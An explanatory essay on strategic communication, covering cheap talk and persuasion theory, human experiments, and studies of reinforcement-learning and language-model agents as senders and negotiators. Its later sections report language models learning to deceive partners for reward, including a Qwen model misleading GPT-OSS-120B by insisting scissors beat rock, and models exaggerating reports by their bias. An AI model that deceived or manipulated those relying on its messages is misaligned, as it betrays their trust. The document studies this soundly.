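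Suppose a professor writes letters for 30 students, of whom 10 are strong and 20 are weak. A company gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one. The professor gains 1 for every student hired. The company knows the proportions but cannot tell the students apart.

Without letters, the company hires nobody, because two students in three are weak. If the professor commits to honest letters, the company hires the 10 strong students. But the professor can get more students hired by recommending all the strong students and nearly half of the weak ones. Slightly more than half the recommended students are then strong, so the company still gains by hiring all of them.

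| Professor's rule | Students hired | Professor's total gain | Company's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommend only the strong students | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Recommend the strong students and 9 weak ones | 19 | 19 | 1 |
| Recommend everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The professor's rule cannot mislead the company on average, because the company knows how many weak students the rule recommends. In the third row, the company believes that a recommended student is strong with probability 10/19 and that any other student is weak, and both beliefs are correct. Garrido-Merchán gives a similar example in which a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, a prosecutor can choose an investigation that leads the judge to convict 60 per cent.

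The third row is impossible with cheap talk. The professor prefers to recommend even students he knows are weak, so he recommends everyone and the company ignores his recommendations. Other messages would fail too, because if one led to more hiring than another, the professor would send it for every student. The only possible outcome with cheap talk is that the company hires nobody.

Babichenko and colleagues identify two differences between cheap talk and persuasion. In persuasion, the sender commits to a rule for choosing messages. First, every cheap-talk message has to be the sender's best choice in the state where it sends it, while a committed sender faces no such condition. Second, a committed sender can switch to a rule with new messages and the receiver will understand them, but in cheap talk the receiver may respond to an unfamiliar message in any way. Together, these differences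 make the best cheap-talk equilibrium hard to compute, whereas a standard linear program finds the best persuasion rule quickly.

A sender who can commit will sometimes choose the full truth over half-truths. In Crawford and Sobel's game, the sender's average loss is the receiver's average loss plus b², whatever rule the sender commits to. The sender would therefore commit to telling the full truth, because this reduces the receiver's loss to zero.

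### Training a sender to persuade

Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) applied these ideas to learning agents in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their games, one agent sends free messages, another acts on them, and each pursues its own reward. The messages neither bind the sender nor have to be true, so Lin, Li and colleagues compare their channel to that of Cao and colleagues.

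They changed the sender's training in two ways. The first was an update that also runs through the receiver's network. After the sender sends message m in state s and the receiver takes action a, the update is proportional to

W(s, a) · [∇ log φ(m | s) + ∇ log π(a | m)]

where W is the sender's expected payoff, φ is the sender's rule for choosing messages, π is the receiver's policy, and both gradients are with respect to the sender's parameters. The first term in the brackets is the ordinary policy gradient. The second measures how changing the message would change the receiver's action.

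Lin and colleagues argue that the ordinary update is biased without the second term. That claim is doubtful when the receiver's policy is momentarily fixed, because the sender's reward already reflects the receiver's response. The second term may still help by giving the sender more direct information about that response.

The second change was a constraint that makes it worthwhile for the receiver to heed the messages. For every pair of messages m and m′, it requires

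Σ d(s) · φ(m | s) · [π(a | m) − π(a | m′)] · V(s, a) ≥ 0

summed over states s and actions a. Here d(s) is how often the state occurs and V is the receiver's expected payoff. After message m, the receiver must do at least as well with its usual response as it would by responding as if it had received m′. Training penalises the sender when its rule breaks this condition.

In the letters example, let x be the share of weak students whom the professor recommends. If the company hires only recommended students, the condition for a recommendation is 1/3 − 2x/3 ≥ 0, so x can be at most 1/2. Babbling also satisfies the condition, because a receiver that responds the same way to every message makes the left side zero. Lin and colleagues also suggest a stricter version, in which the receiver's total gain must reach a positive minimum.

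They tested the methods on the letters, using two symbols with no built-in meaning and at least 15 random seeds for each curve. The payoffs below are per student, in the outcome each method approached.

| How the professor learned | Professor | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | 0 | 0 |
| Update through the receiver, no constraint | 0 | 0 |
| DIAL, which trains the sender to help the receiver | 1/3 | 1/3 |
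| Either update with the constraint | nearly 2/3 | nearly 0 |

The agents learned a code in the constrained runs, although the symbol for a strong student varied from run to run. Raising the company's required gain or the penalty for breaking the constraint made the professor more honest.

In the second task, the receiver searched a grid for a green apple that it could not see. The sender saw the whole grid but earned points only when the receiver reached a red apple. Both apples appeared at random places, so the two agents' interests usually differed but sometimes coincided. In this task, the update through the receiver and the constraint both mattered. The sender earned less when the receiver could see more of the grid.

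Lin and colleagues present their method as an improvement on the 2018 result, in which self-interested agents did badly with free messages. But cheap talk has no informative equilibrium in the letters game, so professors trained without the constraint did not babble because they failed to learn. The constraint changed the outcome by stopping the professor from recommending every weak student, as a commitment does in the theory. Lin and colleagues say they drop the commitment assumption, since the professor never announces a rule, but the training penalty replaces much of it. Removing the penalty after training and letting both agents keep learning would show whether the messages could stay informative without it.

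The method also needs access to the receiver's network and an estimate of its payoffs during training. Lin and colleagues use this receiver to train the sender, which they expect to persuade other rational agents later. A receiver that looks ahead may be harder to persuade. The company gains almost nothing from the professor's best rule, so it could refuse every student until the letters became more honest and lose very little. Lin and colleagues propose the minimum gain so that the company would lose more by refusing.

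### Lies that a rival can challenge

Checking can be left to the players. *Strategy Masking* (2025) trains reinforcement learners on Coup, a card game in which players claim to hold cards that the others cannot see. A player who lies about its cards is penalized only if another player challenges the claim. The study tests whether a method that splits an agent's reward into parts can suppress lying, not whether the other players come to believe honest claims.

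The incentive to lie in such a game depends on how often rivals challenge. If an unchallenged lie gains 2 points and a challenged one loses 4, lying raises a player's expected score whenever rivals challenge fewer than one lie in three. A player who challenges a true claim usually loses something, so rivals have little reason to challenge when nearly every claim is true, and lying becomes worthwhile again. Occasional checks can therefore make claims informative without making all of them true.

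## Humans and language models, who start with a shared language

A rule against false claims is useful only if the listener understands the claims. People and language models already share a language, so when one negotiator says it wants the cherry, the other understands, and neither has to discover a code by trial and error. If self-interested agents fail to communicate mainly because they cannot find a code, players with a shared language should communicate wherever honest talk benefits them. If incentives are the cause, these players should also stop communicating once their interests conflict enough.

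### People who say more than the theory allows

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, a working paper that became a 2006 journal article, had students play a version of Crawford and Sobel's game. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 with equal probability. The sender saw it and sent one of those numbers, or had the computer pick one at random from several. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. With state s, action a and bias b, the payoffs in points were

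Receiver: 110 − 10|a − s|^1.4

Sender: 110 − 10|a − s − b|^1.4

No two students played each other more than once, and the computer drew new roles in every round, so nobody could punish a particular liar later.

The table compares the correlations in the most informative equilibrium with those in the experiment. A correlation between states and messages is evidence of signalling, and one between messages and actions is evidence of listening, because the receiver had no other information.

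| Bias | States grouped in the equilibrium | State and message: predicted, actual | Message and action: predicted, actual | State and action: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | each state separate | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 1 and 3; 5, 7 and 9 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 1; 3 to 9 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | all together (babbling) | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.21 |

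People communicated less as the conflict grew, as the theory predicts, but they still communicated at a bias of 4, where babbling is the only equilibrium. Economists call this overcommunication. *Numeric vs Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) reports that 25 years of experiments support the prediction that people convey less information as conflict grows, but give little or no support to the specific pattern of messages and actions that the theory predicts.

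At a bias of 4, the extra talk helped senders and hurt receivers. Senders averaged 36.9 points, compared with 29.5 under babbling, while receivers averaged 65.8 instead of 71.6. A receiver could have earned 71.6 by ignoring the messages and choosing 5 every time. By the standard that Noukhovitch and colleagues applied to their neural networks, this was manipulation, because the sender gained at the receiver's expense.

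The messages contained useful information, but receivers trusted them too much. When senders said "5" at this bias, the average state was only 3.25. Based on the frequencies Cai and Wang report, a receiver who chose 5 after this message would have averaged about 70 points, and one who chose 3 about 80.

One session repeated the game with a bias of 4 for 31 rounds, and the researchers found no clear movement towards babbling. But each self-interested pair in the 2018 negotiation experiment played 64 million games. The human results mostly show how people who already have a language begin to play, and don't show how rewards would change their play over a much longer period.

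### Dislike of lying or limited reasoning

Some people may tell the truth because they dislike lying or care about the person they would mislead. Others may be trying to get the best result for themselves but wrongly predict how the listener will respond.

Cai and Wang explain their results by supposing that players reason only a few steps ahead. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes it. A slightly more sophisticated sender expects to be believed, so it reports the state plus its bias. A receiver that expects this subtracts the bias. With a bias of 4, the more sophisticated sender says "5" when the state is 1, "7" when it is 3, and "9" for every higher state because the scale ends there.

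This fits the data on the message "5". In 44 per cent of those cases the state was 1, as it would be if the sender had added 4, and in another 29 per cent it was 5, as it would be if the sender had told the truth. Cai and Wang could assign about three-quarters of the students to such a type. The mixture of types also explains how people could overcommunicate while earning roughly what the equilibrium predicts at moderate biases. Some receivers subtracted the bias from honest messages, and others believed exaggerated ones. Both mistakes wasted much of the extra information.

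However, the researchers also got a fairly good fit from a model in which players correctly predict each other's behaviour but sometimes make mistakes, so a good fit does not prove the explanation.

*Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) reports an experiment designed to separate dislike of lying from limited reasoning. The sender sees a colour, either blue or green, and can say "blue", "green" or "either". The receiver then chooses X, Y or Z. Each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's.

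| Receiver's choice | If the colour is blue | If the colour is green |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80, 80 | 30, 10 |
| Y | 10, 10 | 10, 80 |
| Z | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

In the only equilibrium outcome, the receiver learns nothing and chooses Z. But if a sender sees blue and expects to be believed, it gets 80 by saying so, and can therefore be honest without a moral motive. A sender that sees green and expects to be believed does best to say "either", which leads to Z and a payoff of 50.

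Lafky and colleagues put two people in each role and had each pair exchange suggestions before deciding, to find out what players expected. The same people also played a game where they announced their intentions, and reported private information to the experimenter in a task with no opponent. In each round, players knew whether the result would count towards their opponent's pay. If concern for the opponent drove honesty, people should have been more honest when it did count.

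Lafky and colleagues found no sign of this. Honesty in the task without an opponent also poorly predicted honesty in the games, and the great majority of truthful messages about private information were best responses to what the senders believed about receivers. These results favour limited reasoning as the main cause, although they don't rule out a dislike of lying in other settings. *Cheap Talk Games* provides further support. It compares the same Taiwanese subjects in a five-state game and a simpler three-state one, and finds that their behaviour was closer to equilibrium in the simpler game. A simpler game makes the other side easier to predict, but would not obviously make lying less unpleasant.

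Limited reasoning of this kind depends on a shared language. A sender can expect a listener to take "5" literally only because "5" already has a literal meaning. Invented symbols start without literal meanings, so this reasoning gives no grounds for expecting agents that use them to overcommunicate.

### Talking before naming a price

In bargaining, extra honesty can help both sides. Suppose a buyer and a seller each write down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Each knows only its own value for the item, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

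Chatterjee and Samuelson identified an equilibrium in which the buyer understates its value and the seller overstates its own, so the buyer and seller trade only if the item is worth at least 1/4 more to the buyer. They obtain 27/32 (about 84 per cent) of the possible gains. No equilibrium does better, even if they can talk first, because each has a motive to misrepresent its value.

Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) found in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* that people who could talk did better than the best equilibrium allows, especially when they talked face to face. They attribute this to pairs agreeing on a single price that reflected both parties' values.

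Suppose the item is worth 0.6 to the buyer and 0.5 to the seller. In the equilibrium above, the buyer writes about 0.48 and the seller about 0.58, so they miss a profitable trade. If they instead agree to write 0.55 and both do so, each gains 0.05. Neither then has a reason to break the agreement. A buyer that wrote less would lose the trade, and one that wrote more would pay more. The promise to write 0.55 is therefore self-committing in Farrell and Rabin's sense. It works much like the repeated offers that closed deals in the modified negotiation game of 2021.

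The talk that leads to the price is more vulnerable to lying. The buyer could claim that the item was worth only 0.52 to it and push the price down to 0.51. If every buyer and seller lied like this whenever it was profitable, they could not do better than the equilibrium. The high efficiency that Valley and colleagues observed therefore suggests that people revealed more than they would have out of self-interest alone.

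Face-to-face talk may also convey things that text lacks, such as tone or expression. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman compared face-to-face talk, written messages and no talk in a similar price game in *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*. Written messages are the closest of these to the channels researchers give artificial agents.

### Language models that add their bias to the truth

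Language models also start with ordinary words, which they learned from text and later training rather than from playing the game. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each prompt gave the true state, the bias and the sender's payoff rule, and asked for one short message. The researchers tested five biases and 200 states, using prompts that were neutral, told the model to maximise its payoff, or stressed honesty. Including later additions, they collected 39,569 responses.

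The receiver was a statistical program that estimated the average state behind each kind of message. The table measures information on the earlier scale, where 0 is babbling and 1 is the full truth. The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 per cent of its responses.

| Bias | Most intervals in any equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information from the models |
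|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models usually reported the state plus the bias, rather than grouping the states into a few broad categories. With a state of 0.40 and a bias of 0.12, for example, the typical message was 0.52. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reports were within 0.002 of the sum. Telling a model to maximise its own payoff, rather than stressing honesty, made almost no difference to how much it revealed.

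These messages are false if taken literally, but they reveal the state to anyone who knows how the sender exaggerates. The program learned to subtract the 0.12 and recovered 0.40. A person who took the report at face value would have chosen 0.52, as the biased sender wanted. The study's title, *Truthful AI Advisors*, could therefore mislead, because a high information score shows that a well-informed receiver could learn a lot, not that the sender is honest.

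The results also don't show that the models would avoid vagueness when it was to their advantage. At a bias of 0.12, a sender that reveals the state to this receiver has an average loss of 0.014, compared with 0.050 for one that uses the two equilibrium intervals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that vagueness would have been a mistake against such a receiver.

If a receiver had learned to subtract 0.12, a sender could do even better by reporting 0.64 instead of 0.52 until the receiver adjusted again. The models had no chance to discover this because they received no rewards and did not learn from one message to the next. By contrast, the simple learners that Condorelli and Furlan trained on payoffs in nearly the same game mostly settled close to an equilibrium. The language models' openness is therefore evidence about habits from earlier training, not about whether it would last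 under self-interested rewards.

### What a hint about the equilibrium changed

The researchers then told the models how many intervals the best equilibrium has and counted how often a message named a correct interval. In a separate test, they told the models a number that was too high by two, for which no equilibrium exists. The ranges cover the four positive biases.

| Model | Named a correct interval after the right hint | Named one after the wrong hint |
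|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B | almost never | almost never |

The first four are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. They could often state the equilibrium when given its size as a hint, but they did not use it without the hint. Following the hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

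The wrong hint tested whether a model was working out the intervals or just producing as many as the prompt asked for. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash often overrode the hint and named the true intervals. GPT-5.5 mostly used labels such as "Interval 9" that matched the impossible number in the hint. When the hint was correct, it may have calculated the intervals or reproduced a known formula.

The hint also exposed an error in how the researchers measured the messages, and such errors can make an informative channel look empty. Their original program took the first number in each message, so it recorded "Interval 7" as 7 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, it reported that GPT-5.5 used only two categories and scored 0.17. After a correction, it found six of a possible seven categories and a score of 0.54. Another program, which compared the general meaning of messages, did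 not distinguish between numbers and so classified nearly full revelation as near-babbling.

### Negotiators trained with an agreeable partner

To learn how rewards affect a shared language, researchers have to train the agents in the game. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis and colleagues used 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of people, each with private values for the items, divided books, hats and balls. They first trained a neural network to imitate the dialogues, then used REINFORCE to train one copy to maximise its own points while negotiating with a fixed copy.

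Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Be Selfish, But Wisely* that a self-interested agent learns never to compromise when it trains against a model that imitates human dialogues. About 80 per cent of the human dialogues ended in agreement, so the imitator learned to agree to almost anything. In one example, it says "deal" to a division that gives it 0 points and its self-interested partner 8 out of 10. Human partners often walk away from an agent that won't compromise, and then both get nothing.

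Chawla and colleagues changed the reward, the training partner, or both. Their fair reward was the agent's own points minus 0.75 times the difference between the two sides' points. They trained some agents against a stubborn partner, which had already learned to pursue only its own points. If a conversation reached 20 turns without a deal, both sides got 0. About 100 people then negotiated with each type of agent.

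| Agent's reward | Training partner | Person's points | Agent's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Agreeable imitator | 4.70 | 5.58 | 20% |
| Own points | Fair agent | 4.59 | 5.20 | 24% |
| Own points | Stubborn agent | 6.18 | 5.90 | 10% |
| Fair | Agreeable imitator | 5.72 | 5.99 | 5% |

The first three agents had the same reward. The one trained with a stubborn partner reached more deals, and its human partners earned more, because it had learned that refusing to compromise could leave it with nothing. The differences in the agents' own points were not statistically significant.

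The contrast was greater when agents negotiated with each other. The agent that had trained with the imitator averaged 8.7 points against an agent with a fair reward. Against a copy of itself, it averaged only 1.1, because both copies kept repeating their demands. Two copies of the agent that had trained with a stubborn partner averaged 5.9 each.

In one conversation, a person who valued only the book began by asking for it. The agent valued the ball at 5, the book at 2 and each of three hats at 1. It first asked for the ball and the book, but its final proposal respected the person's honest request, and it settled for the ball and two hats. The person got 10 points and the agent got 7, for a total of 17 out of a possible 18.

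These results show that self-interested training can produce useful bargaining in a human language. They do not isolate the effect of cheap talk, because the same sentences contained both offers and hints about values, and Chawla and colleagues did not compare their agents with silent ones. They also kept the training partner fixed because training became unstable when the partner changed too, as Lewis and colleagues had found earlier.

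### Habits that rewards leave alone, and habits they change

In Trust-and-Split, the coin game of Piche and colleagues, each agent sends its message before both claim coins, so what an agent says is separate from the coins it claims.

In a single round, claiming all ten coins is always the best choice. If the other side claims c coins, an agent that claims ten gets 100/(10 + c) of them under the proportional rule, and it would never get more by claiming fewer. A listener that cares only about that round therefore gains nothing from knowing the other side's hand, because it should claim all ten whatever that hand is.

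Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximize their own rewards, and all ended up claiming greedily. For a while, some Qwen models earned more than greedy play would have given them, but they later lost the gains. Training changed only the agents' claims, which affected how many coins they got, and their reports stayed honest.

The training also included a small penalty for moving away from the original model's choice of words, and it had no entropy bonus in this game. Both settings would help preserve the model's existing habit of honesty, even though honesty earned no reward. The agents in the 2018 experiment had no such habit, so the messages could look very different in the two experiments even if the channel was equally useless in both.

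Models were less likely to stay honest when they could gain by lying. GPT-OSS-120B changed its claims in response to what it heard, and a Qwen model learned to mislead it. The Qwen model began to gain from this after about 50 training steps, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock. The same thing happened in a single run against GPT-5 nano, after about 150 steps.

GPT-OSS-120B could have caught this lie from its knowledge of the rules. But in a conversation that the researchers examined, it spent its reasoning on arithmetic and did not consider that its partner might be deceiving it. Both exploited models were running with low reasoning effort, so the result may not apply when they reason for longer.

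The effect of self-interested training on a shared language therefore depends on how the other side responds. A listener that ignores messages leaves the speaker's habits in place, honest or not, while one that believes them too easily rewards deception. A partner that can refuse a bad deal gives the speaker a reason to compromise, as in Chawla's experiment. A partner that punishes greed in later rounds can make cooperation in the speaker's interest, as Piche's shaping agents did. The speaker doesn't need to care about its partner's payoff in any of these cases.

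Instructions worked less well than this kind of training. Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to report its hand honestly, give the coins to whichever side valued them more, and retaliate after a lie or a greedy claim. The model did not achieve the robust cooperation of the trained shaping agents.

Training can also damage the shared language, even when the agents' rewards give them a use for it. In the shaping runs that ended in greed, the models' wording drifted until they no longer followed the required format. In the runs that broke down on another model, Olmo 3, word choice became much more random after about 400 steps and the messages became malformed.
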